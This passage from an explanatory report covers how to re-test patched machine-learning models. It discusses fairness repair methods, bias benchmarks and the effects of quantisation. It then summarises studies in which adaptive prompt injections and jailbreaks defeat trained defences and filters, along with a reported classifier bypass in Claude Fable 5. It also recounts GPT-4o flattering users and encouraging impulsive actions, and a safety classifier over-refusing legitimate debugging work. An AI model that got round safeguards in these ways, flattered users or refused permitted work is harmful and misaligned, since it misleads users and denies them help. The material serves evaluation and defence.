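Openja and colleagues built a repair method called FairFLRep that needs this choice as an input. It looks in the network's last layer for weights that strongly influence the output and contribute more to errors about the disadvantaged group than to errors about the other group. It then searches for new values for those weights that reduce the fairness measure the user picked. The search doesn't consider accuracy.

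The team compared it with Arachne, the neuron-repair method described earlier, which aims to correct errors in general. The comparison used four collections of face photographs, from which the networks predicted gender, and four sets of records about students, criminal defendants, incomes and health care. The team repeated each experiment 30 times.

| Task | Comparisons | FairFLRep fairer | FairFLRep more accurate | FairFLRep less accurate |
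|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, groups by gender | 32 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| Faces, groups by race or age | 24 | 23 | 10 | 11 |
| Records, groups by gender or race | 28 | 26 | 0 | 16 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The paper's text gives 10 accuracy losses, but its detailed results contain 16. The fairness wins are less impressive than they look, since each one uses the measure that FairFLRep had just optimised and Arachne had not. The first row is also hard to interpret. A perfect gender classifier labels every man and no woman "male", which would count as extreme unfairness under the printed formula for selection rates, so the team presumably calculated that measure another way.

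The results for the other methods matter more to someone re-testing a patch. Arachne sometimes made a network less fair. On the records, Arachne and a method that retrains on extra examples improved overall accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, as in the two-group example. Repairs that aimed at fairness could also make it worse. One variant used Arachne to choose the weights and a fairness measure to adjust them. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, it widened the gaps between age groups on all four measures. Those gaps had been fairly small in the original networks, so there was little room for improvement.

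SHARPEN, the neuron-repair method from Sun and colleagues, reduced unfairness by 78 percent on average in small networks that predict income and creditworthiness, and lowered accuracy by 1.8 percent. The reduction in unfairness ranged from 57 percent for gender to 91 percent for race, both on the income data. A different search procedure reduced unfairness by 87 percent on average but lowered accuracy by 3.0 percent.

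Sun and colleagues define unfairness as how much the spread of predictions differs between two groups, and they report no error rates by group. The loan patch would have scored well on that measure. Adjusting randomly chosen neurons also cut unfairness between races by 36 percent, although it did almost nothing in the team's security repairs. That suggests the measure is fairly easy to lower without finding the cause of the unfairness.

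### What bias tests for language models measure

A chatbot rarely gives a yes-or-no answer that a tester can sort into true and false positives, so most bias tests for language models set up an artificial situation in which a fair answer is obvious.

One kind of bias test uses questions that the text can't answer. *BBQ*, the best-known example, might describe a meeting between an older and a younger person and ask who failed to follow the discussion. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and the test measures how often the model picks the stereotyped person instead. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) explains that BBQ also has versions with enough information to answer the question, which test whether a stereotype overrides the correct answer.

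Other tests change only a name or a stated characteristic to see whether the model treats the person differently. DiscrimEval describes 70 hypothetical decisions, varies the person's gender, race and age, and compares the model's probability of answering yes. A provider can do the same with its own users' requests. In an invented example, it sends each of 1,000 requests twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The baseline's decisions differ for 20 requests, 11 in favour of A and 9 in favour of B. The patched model's decisions differ for 50, 40 in favour of A and 10 in favour of B. The paired test applies here too, and a split at least as uneven as 40–10 would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 trials. Sending some requests twice with the same name shows how often decisions differ through randomness alone.

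Refusals need a separate count because standard scoring can hide differences in how often a model declines. The tester sends the same harmless request about different groups, or in different languages, and compares the refusal rates. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) removes refusals and empty answers before calculating scores, which makes the remaining answers easier to compare. But if a patch made a model refuse questions about one religion, those questions would be missing from the results.

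The result can also depend on how a test measures bias. Some tests compare the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and to its opposite, so that a score of 50 percent means no preference. When Marcuzzi and colleagues stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 3 bits, its score on one such test fell from 73.4 to 66.7, which looks like an improvement. But on BBQ's ambiguous questions, which the model answered in text, its bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0. Its score on MMLU, the general exam, dropped from 63 to 43 percent. The researchers explain that compression had made the model less confident in both kinds of sentence without making it less biased. A patch that damages a model's language ability could produce the same false improvement.

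### How well the tests predict harm

Even a sound test may have little to do with what users experience. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three artificial tests of stereotypes about gender and occupation with three more realistic tasks, in which seven models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The two sets of results did not correspond, and the least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than would be expected by chance. Seven models is a small sample and the models are now old, but more recent work gives no reason to trust a single benchmark. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked a set of models with several widely used methods and found that the rankings differed.

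Comparing two versions of one model in a re-test is easier than ranking different models, and a large change on any of these tests is worth investigating. But an unchanged BBQ score is weak evidence that a recruitment assistant still treats applicants alike, so the release decision should rest mainly on tests built from the product's real tasks, with public benchmarks as an extra check.

### Bias after compression

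Researchers have been able to compare many models before and after compression. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues reported that pruning image classifiers hardly changed overall accuracy but disproportionately harmed performance on features that were rare in the training data, which often belong to under-represented groups of people. Results for recent language models are more mixed.

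The largest comparison is *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), which tested ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and five quantised versions of each, on about 85,000 questions from 13 bias datasets. After correction for multiple comparisons, only 11.4 percent of the overall bias scores had changed significantly, and they were about as likely to improve as to worsen. The overall effect was negligible on BBQ, on the stereotype test StereoSet, and on two tests that change a person's sex, race or age in questions about income and credit.

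Individual answers were much less stable. Even where the overall score showed no significant change, 13 to 14 percent of answers flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test, as did 21 percent in a set of multi-turn conversations. These rates are far higher than Kübler and colleagues saw with unchanged weights, though on different tasks. The figure for conversations is less certain because another model classified the answers as biased or unbiased, and it overcounted changes on some of the other datasets.

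Answers were most likely to flip when the model had spread its probability widely over the options. These uncertain answers changed 10 to 20 percent of the time on most datasets, while confident ones usually changed less than 2 percent of the time. This fits the linear model's prediction about answers near the threshold better than the results for refusals did. Testers can also use this uncertainty to easily find multiple-choice questions worth repeating.

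The flips did not cancel out within every group. Across all models, biased answers about short people on BBQ fell by 1.1 percent and those about men rose by 1.6 percent. In the quantised versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the changes were −10.3 and +7 percent. The paper's most quoted range, from −14.1 to +18.6 percent, combines two different models, although the text describes it as variation within one model. These extremes also exaggerate the typical effect, because they are the largest changes among many comparisons.

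Marcuzzi and colleagues found more of a trend when they tested four models in seven quantised forms. Stereotyping and unfair decisions tended to increase in generated answers, mostly with strong compression. But most differences between groups changed little. The accuracy gap between sentences about men and sentences about women generally changed by less than 3 points, and gaps in toxicity rarely changed by more than 5.

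Even on BBQ, the two teams got different results. Hua and colleagues saw almost no overall effect, while Marcuzzi and colleagues saw bias rise in most compressed versions of Llama but few of Qwen. This may be because Hua and colleagues took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, whereas Marcuzzi and colleagues scored the answer it wrote. Small tests also add noise. On one with only 200 prompts, the gap between the rates at which Llama gave men and women the favourable answer was 6.1 points before compression, 0.6 in one 8-bit version and 13.8 in another. A provider that tested only one of those versions could have drawn the wrong conclusion about 8-bit storage.

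Both studies found that 8-bit versions usually stayed closer to the original than 4-bit ones. In the study by Hua and colleagues, about 2 percent of overall scores changed significantly with 8-bit weights, compared with 9 to 13 percent with the 4-bit methods. Larger models in that study were not consistently more stable. Compression also changed which model was least biased. On the multi-turn conversations, Qwen 2.5 3B went from fifth place to first. A customer who picks a model for its low bias and then runs a compressed copy may therefore no longer have the least biased one.

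Neither team tested fine-tuning or factual edits, so their results may not apply to these kinds of patch. Quantisation rounds the weights without targeting any particular behaviour, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them to fit the training examples. If those examples portray one group differently from others, the patch could shift many answers about that group in the same direction, and the flips would not cancel out.

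## Re-testing resistance to attack: old attacks, new attacks and wrongly refused requests

An attacker can study the patched model and try new attacks, whereas the questions in an accuracy or bias test stay the same. The provider therefore learns little about the new version's resistance by re-running old attacks. The provider has to test resistance even when the patch had nothing to do with security, because some repairs have made image classifiers easier to attack and harmless fine-tuning has often weakened chatbots' refusals.

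The attacks on language models that matter most here are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model answers it when it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that the model does something its user never asked for.

### Why stored attacks lose their force

A stored attack worked because somebody fitted it to the old weights. In the linear model, an attacker who may change an input by a total length of ε does the most damage by pushing directly against the weights w, which lowers the score by ε times the length of w. If the provider replaces w with w′, the same push lowers the score by only

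ε × (length of w′) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the old and new weights. An attacker who pushes against w′ instead gets the full ε × (length of w′).

In an invented example, let w = (1, 0) and w′ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, and let ε be 1. An input scores 0.8 above the threshold on both versions. The old attack succeeds on the baseline, where it lowers the score by 1, but fails on the patched model, where it lowers the score by only 0.6. A new attack lowers the score by 1 on the patched model and succeeds. The patched model is exactly as easy to attack as the baseline, but replaying the old attack makes it look safe. Few patches turn the weights as far as this one. However, if the provider trains the patch on the stored attacks, even a small change may defeat those particular attacks.

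The best real example is Google's work on its Gemini models, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Google generated thousands of prompt injections that worked on Gemini 2.0 and used them to train Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. It then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks tailored to the older model. These attacks had succeeded 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0, compared with 18 percent on Gemini 2.5.

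The team also ran adaptive attacks, which are newly developed against the model being tested. The goal of each attack was to make the model leak a user's passport number through an email or calendar tool. The table shows the share of unseen conversations in which each method's best attack succeeded.

| How the method improves its attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
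|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites it after seeing the target's responses | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| A second model rewrites it, guided by the target's probabilities | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| A program adds random fragments of text and keeps the useful ones | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The six results average 89 percent for Gemini 2.0 and 42 percent for Gemini 2.5, so the training helped, though much less than the replay suggested. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, where the strongest attack still worked almost every time. Gemini 2.5 was also a new model generation, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the security training.

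The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had seen something similar with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how testers, in an exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute, developed new prompt injections on some of a simulated office worker's tasks and tried them on the rest. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 percent. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging tasks, although the testers had not designed them for those tasks.

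### How far defences fall when attackers adapt

The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the 12 defenses are weight patches, because they involve training the model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign had let through 2 percent of a standard set of prompt injections, but an adaptive search got through 96 percent of the time. Circuit Breakers failed against every jailbreak in the test, and StruQ also failed in every case the team tried.

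Defences outside the weights did little better. Two ways of rewording the prompt had held the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to as little as 1 percent, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Of four filters, three let through over 90 percent of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71 percent. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

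People were better attackers than programs. The team ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who together beat every defence on a selected set of cases, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases. The two methods took very different amounts of effort. The team deliberately gave its attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. The success rates therefore don't predict how often an ordinary user would get through.

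### The three parts of the re-test

**Replaying old attacks.** The provider keeps every attack that has worked on any earlier version and runs them all on the baseline and the patched model. This takes little effort and catches faults that return. If a stored attack fails on the baseline but works on the patched model, the tester has found a regression without further searching. A low success rate on the patched model, however, is only to be expected.

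Testers need to try each attack several times. In an experiment reported in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a model answered each jailbreak prompt ten times and a grader scored the answers for harm. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A tester who tried those prompts only once could easily have recorded them as harmless.

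Old attacks also sometimes beat new ones. The Gemini team compared old attacks, fitted to the undefended model, with new attacks fitted to each of eight defences, using three search methods. The old attacks did better in 8 of the 24 comparisons. The team suspects that some defences give the search a noisy signal while leaving the weakness in place. An input should therefore count as vulnerable if either an old or a new attack works on it.

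**Adaptive attacks.** The attackers should know what the patch changed and be able to revise their attacks after seeing the model's responses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who does this can learn where a defence works and where it fails. The Gemini results suggest including goals and tools missing from the patch's training data. As in the CAISI exercise, the attackers should develop their attacks on one set of tasks and measure success on another, so that the result doesn't depend on a few lucky cases.

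The original and patched models need to be tested with the same attackers, number of attempts and grader, or extra effort against one could look like a difference in strength. Sometimes a team can't adapt its attack to a particular defence within its budget. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) names the one defence where this happened, which is better than listing it among those that resisted attack.

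A short adaptive search is still worth running. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Claude models using a method that rewrites its prompt in up to three rounds. Against two of them, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, slightly over half the successes came in the first round. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a template, succeeded in at most 0.2 percent of about 47,000 attempts on each of the two models tested with them. A test suite of only these disguises could miss a serious loss of resistance, because the original and patched models would both score close to zero.

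A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. The re-test therefore also has to include requests the model should answer and compare how many it refuses before and after the patch.

### Counting robustness flips

Suppose a tester runs a new attack search against each version of an image classifier, using the same 1,000 images. The baseline resists the attacks on 550 images, and the patched model resists them on 600.

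| | Patched model resists | Attack succeeds on patched model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline resists** | 510 | 40 | 550 |
| **Attack succeeds on baseline** | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate falls from 45 to 40 percent of all images. In a paired test, chance would produce a split as uneven as 90 to 40 only about once in 100,000 trials, so there is little doubt that the improvement is real. The 95 percent interval for the reduction is 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points.

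Even so, the patched model fails under attack on 40 images where the baseline resisted. They make up 4.0 percent of all images and 7.3 percent of those on which the baseline resisted. If most of them show stop signs, a maker of driver-assistance software may prefer the old model.

Some of the 40 may be false alarms, because a search can miss a real weakness. Suppose that the baseline is vulnerable on 500 of the images and each search finds 90 percent of the weaknesses, independently of any earlier search. The first search of the baseline would find about 450. A second search of the same baseline would also find about 450, but about 45 of those would be images on which the first search had failed. The tester would count these as negative flips even though the model had not been patched.

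The tester can remove many of these false regressions by taking each attack that worked on the patched model and trying it on the baseline. If it works there too, the image was already vulnerable before the patch. Trying the baseline's successful attacks on the patched model removes false improvements in the same way. Running the attack search twice on the baseline shows how many flips remain by chance after these checks.

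### Training that tries to prevent robustness flips

Replacing a model can make individual inputs easier to attack, and a provider might try to prevent this during training. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) first measured the problem in seven image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack. The classifiers sorted small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories. An attack could change each colour value by up to about 3 percent, and the team searched for new attacks on every model. Replacing a model with a more robust one made about 2 to 6 percent of all test images newly vulnerable.

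Their remedy adds a constraint to training:

minimise the error on all images, subject to (error on images the old model got right under attack) ≤ a small limit

In practice, a penalty replaces the strict limit. The program starts from the new, more robust model and attacks each training image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum of three quantities: the error on the attacked image, the distance from the new model's original output, and the distance from the old model's output. The last quantity counts only if the old model classifies the attacked image correctly, so the new model isn't penalized for differing from the old one where the old one failed.

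The team tried this on ten replacements where the new model was both more accurate and more robust than the old one, choosing the ten that had caused the most robustness flips. It also tried positive-congruent training, the earlier method from Yan and colleagues, which keeps the new model close to the old one on ordinary images but does not account for attacks. The figures below are averages over the ten replacements, as shares of 2,000 test images.

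| | Plain replacement | Positive-congruent training | Robustness-congruent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on ordinary images | 12.1% | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| Negative flips in accuracy | 2.9% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Wrong under attack | 39.2% | 54.3% | 39.5% |
| Negative flips in robustness | 4.9% | 16.0% | 4.7% |

Positive-congruent training more than halved the accuracy flips but more than tripled the robustness flips. A provider that checked only accuracy would have chosen this method and released a model much more vulnerable to attack.

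Robustness-congruent training avoided that damage but did little to fix the original problem. It reduced robustness flips by 0.18 percentage points on average, or fewer than four images in 2,000, and increased them in three of the ten replacements. The reduction in accuracy flips, about 20 images per replacement, is more convincing. Angioni and colleagues write that the method only mitigates the regression.

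It also takes more computation than just installing the new model. The team ran 12 further passes through 40,000 training images, creating a new attack for each image on every pass, and compared four settings of the penalty to find the best. They used a fast, one-step attack to limit the computation. Training requires both the old and new models, and the resulting model's error rate on ordinary images is about 3 percentage points higher than with positive-congruent training. The same balance may not hold for a large language model, where each attack can take thousands of queries.

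### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts on the patched model and none succeeds. If each attempt really has a chance p of success, the probability of seeing no successes is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an attack's true success rate is 1 percent, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 300 failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. As a rule of thumb, n failures in a row rule out success rates above roughly 3 ÷ n, so ruling out rates above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failures.

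A rate of 1 percent may sound low, but attackers can try again. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Real attempts are rarely independent. When CAISI repeated five prompt-injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57 percent chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern in Anthropic's system card of February 2026. Without safeguards, the success rate of prompt injections rose from 17.8 percent on the first attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th, a level that independent attempts would have passed within ten. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent.

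The likely explanation is that attacks succeed against some targets almost every time and against others almost never. If 1 percent of attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating one randomly chosen attack 100 times still gives a 1 percent chance of success, while trying 100 different attacks gives a 63 percent chance. The tester should therefore report the success rate after one attempt and after many, and say whether the attempts repeated one attack or used different ones.

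The 300 failed attempts are also weaker evidence if they aren't independent. If the tester repeated 30 attacks ten times each, and each attack either always works or never does, the tester has only 30 results. Thirty failures are compatible with about 10 percent of such attacks working. Neither calculation covers an attack unlike any in the test, however many attempts the tester makes.

### Measuring over-refusal

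A patched model can score better in an attack test just because it answers less often. Franco's comparison shows how much this can matter. He sent the three Claude models the same 7,826 harmful requests using both the method that rewrites its prompt over several rounds and one that makes a single attempt at persuasion. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI graders judged the answer harmful.

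| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success of both methods, all attempts | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Success of rewriting, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success of rewriting, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success of persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Success of persuasion, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

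Most of Fable 5's large apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 in resisting rewriting disappears when only answered attempts are counted. The difference in resistance to persuasion remains, and the newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst on it. But the success rate of rewriting on requests about child safety fell from 10.2 percent for Fable 5 to 5.5 percent for Fable 5.1.

The comparison between the two Fable models is less certain than these figures look, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 and didn't re-run Fable 5 with it. He considers the direction of the change defensible but not its size. The rates for answered attempts also don't compare the models on the same requests, because each model answered a different set. A provider re-testing a patch can avoid this by also comparing the two versions on only the attempts that both answered.

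Grading also needs care. In about a fifth of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 that Franco read by hand, the response began with something like a refusal but then gave the attacker what they wanted. A grader that reads only the opening would count these responses as safe. The program that steered the rewriting had the opposite problem and counted too many attacks as successful, especially against Fable 5. The panel upheld 60 percent of the successes the program had flagged for Fable 5 and 94 percent for Fable 5.1. The two models would have looked nearly equal, with attack success rates of about 8 and 9 percent, if the program's flags had been the only measure.

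Attacks alone can't show whether a patched model refuses too many legitimate requests, so the tester also needs ordinary requests from the product's users and legitimate ones that resemble those that exposed the fault. If the patch stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison, the test should include a parent asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A legitimate request counts as wrongly refused if the model declines it, a filter blocks it, or the answer leaves out what the user needed. If the system passes the request to a weaker model, the tester should count that separately, because the user still gets an answer.

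In an invented example, the baseline wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 legitimate requests and the patched model refuses 50. The patched model refuses 35 that the baseline answered and answers 5 that the baseline refused. If users send a million requests a month, that is about 30,000 more wrong refusals. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the patched model wrongly refuses at least 300 more legitimate requests for each attack the patch stops. That may be justified if the attacks could kill people, but not if they only produce rude jokes.

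The design of a defence can also cause over-refusal, which an attack test would not reveal. In the Gemini experiments, one of the most effective defences was a warning in the prompt not to reveal the user's private information. It cut the success rate of the strongest attack on the calendar task to 10.8 percent with Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 percent with Gemini 2.5. But people sometimes want an assistant to send their passport number to a travel agent, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* acknowledges that the warning could interfere with such requests.

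### The Claude Fable 5 redeployment

In June 2026 Anthropic had to correct a reported bypass under unusual pressure. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small number of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit one.

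After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic responded to the bypass with a new safety classifier, a filter for dangerous requests and answers. The company mentions no change to Fable 5's weights, so it apparently changed the system around the model. If the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

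Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. This figure comes from re-running a known attack. In its account, Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on, whether anyone reworked the technique to get past the new classifier, or how often other attacks succeed. If just under 1 percent of attempts get past the classifier, a persistent attacker might succeed fairly soon, although repeated attempts may not be independent. Anthropic also says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

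CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both are "extraordinarily strong". It was right to test both, but Anthropic gives no figures from those tests, and calling both sets of safeguards strong doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

There is also some doubt about how serious the original bypass was. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Its classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argues that the bypass let through only requests within that margin. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but comparing other models is a reasonable way to test it. The company has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow,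 and how easy they are to use and to find. A re-test can use the same criteria to separate trivial successes from dangerous ones, which an attack success rate alone doesn't do.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an outside estimate based on Mercor's own benchmarks. Fable 5 solved 54.8 percent of software engineering tasks after its return, about 10 points less than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.7 to 50.3 percent. It solved 243 of 480 professional services tasks, compared with 246 before.

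That pattern fits a classifier that misclassifies debugging as hacking, and Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier. But the scores don't show how many requests it rerouted, or how many of those Opus 4.8 then answered well. They count only failed tasks, so they don't capture slightly worse answers from the older model.

Fable 5's safeguards also make any such score hard to interpret. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that a score without the classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. To separate the model's effect from the classifiers', a tester has to run legitimate requests with the classifiers on and off, which outside evaluators usually can't do. They can still record the test date and count the requests blocked or passed to another model.

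## Deciding whether to release the patched model

In most re-tests, some measures improve, some get worse and some are too imprecise to judge. As with the accuracy margin, a measure passes if its whole interval is within the limit the team set beforehand, and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the team should test more cases or treat the measure as not passed.

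Averaging the measures into one score can let a gain in accuracy hide harm to a small group. It is better to work out who would be harmed under each choice and how badly, including the people the original fault is still harming.

### A worked decision

Suppose a model flags fractures in X-rays for a group of hospitals but misses 30 percent of one kind of elbow fracture in children. The provider patches and re-tests the model. The figures in this example are invented.

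| Measure | Baseline | Patched model | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow fractures missed in children | 30% | 5% | At most 10% | Pass |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 94.2% | Loss of at most 1 point | Pass |
| Fractures missed in patients over 80 | 6% | 10% | Rise of at most 2 points | Fail |
| Success rate of newly devised attacks | 20% | 20% | Rise of at most 3 points | Pass |

Among 1,000 fractures in patients over 80, the patched model missed 55 that the unpatched model had caught and caught 15 that it had missed. The 95 percent interval for the rise in the miss rate is 2.4 to 5.6 points. The whole interval is above the limit, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

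Each month the hospitals see 1,000 of these elbow fractures and 2,000 fractures in patients over 80. If nothing changes for other patients, the four choices compare like this:

| Choice | Missed in children, per month | Missed in over-80s, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Release with restrictions: old version for over-80s | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| Repair again, using the old version meanwhile | 300 | 120 | 420 until a new patch passes |
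| Keep the old version | 300 | 120 | 420 |

The restricted release is the best option if the hospitals' software reliably passes on each patient's age. The provider then has to run two versions and test the routing between them, including what happens when the age is missing. It should also start a second repair, because otherwise patients over 80 would never benefit from later patches. A second repair is not enough by itself, because some version has to read the X-rays in the meantime.

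Extra safeguards are another way to restrict a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own rules, and that the company released it with much stronger protections against harmful hacking. Such safeguards need their own test for over-refusal, as the return of Fable 5 showed.

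The choice is harder if the hospitals can't route patients by age, because releasing the patched model to everyone prevents 250 missed elbow fractures in children but causes about 80 missed fractures in patients over 80. Release does less harm unless a missed fracture in an elderly patient is more than about three times as bad as one in a child. Given the interval, that threshold could be anywhere from about two to five times. Doctors should make this judgement, not the patch's developers, because a missed hip fracture can kill an 85-year-old.

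Besides the total, the provider should consider which patients the patch harms. The old version served elderly patients acceptably. By releasing the patched model, the provider would knowingly make it worse for them in order to help others, which is what it set the limit to prevent. If it releases the model anyway, it should treat the release as an exception, have someone outside the patch team approve it for a fixed period, and warn the hospitals.

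The harm of keeping the old version depends on how well people can compensate for the fault. If a radiologist checks every child's elbow X-ray and catches four-fifths of the fractures the model misses, the old version's total falls from 420 to 180 a month. That is nearly as good as the restricted release, but it takes up radiologists' time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model tell users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

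OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several scoring methods rate them, and a program adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

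The new model did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet no release test measured it. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and released the model.

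The user trial was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied on signs such as thumbs-ups and stated preferences, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of feedback, so the trial partly tested whether the training had achieved its aim rather than whether that aim was good.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

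OpenAI initially thought that the changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, may together have weakened the main score that had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The weights may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as writing that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Testing the old and new weights with both system messages would have shown how much the weights and the system message each contributed.

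A provider can't cancel a release every time a tester has a vague feeling that something is wrong, but it can ask the tester for examples, write several dozen similar prompts, and have people compare the two versions' answers without knowing which is which. In this case, that comparison might have shown before the release that "slightly off" meant a measurable rise in flattery.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

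After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first, and it promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

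There is good evidence that OpenAI now measures sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying ones. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score to train the new models. If the test used a similar grader, some of the improvement may come from the models learning to score well with that grader.

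The same card reports that the new model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on two categories of forbidden content, threatening hate and sexual exploitation, though staff who read the answers in the second category judged them low in severity. The model was also worse at putting a developer's or OpenAI's instructions ahead of a user's. OpenAI released it anyway and promised improvements. For a smaller update, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August 2025 with its 3 October replacement on several new sets of tests.

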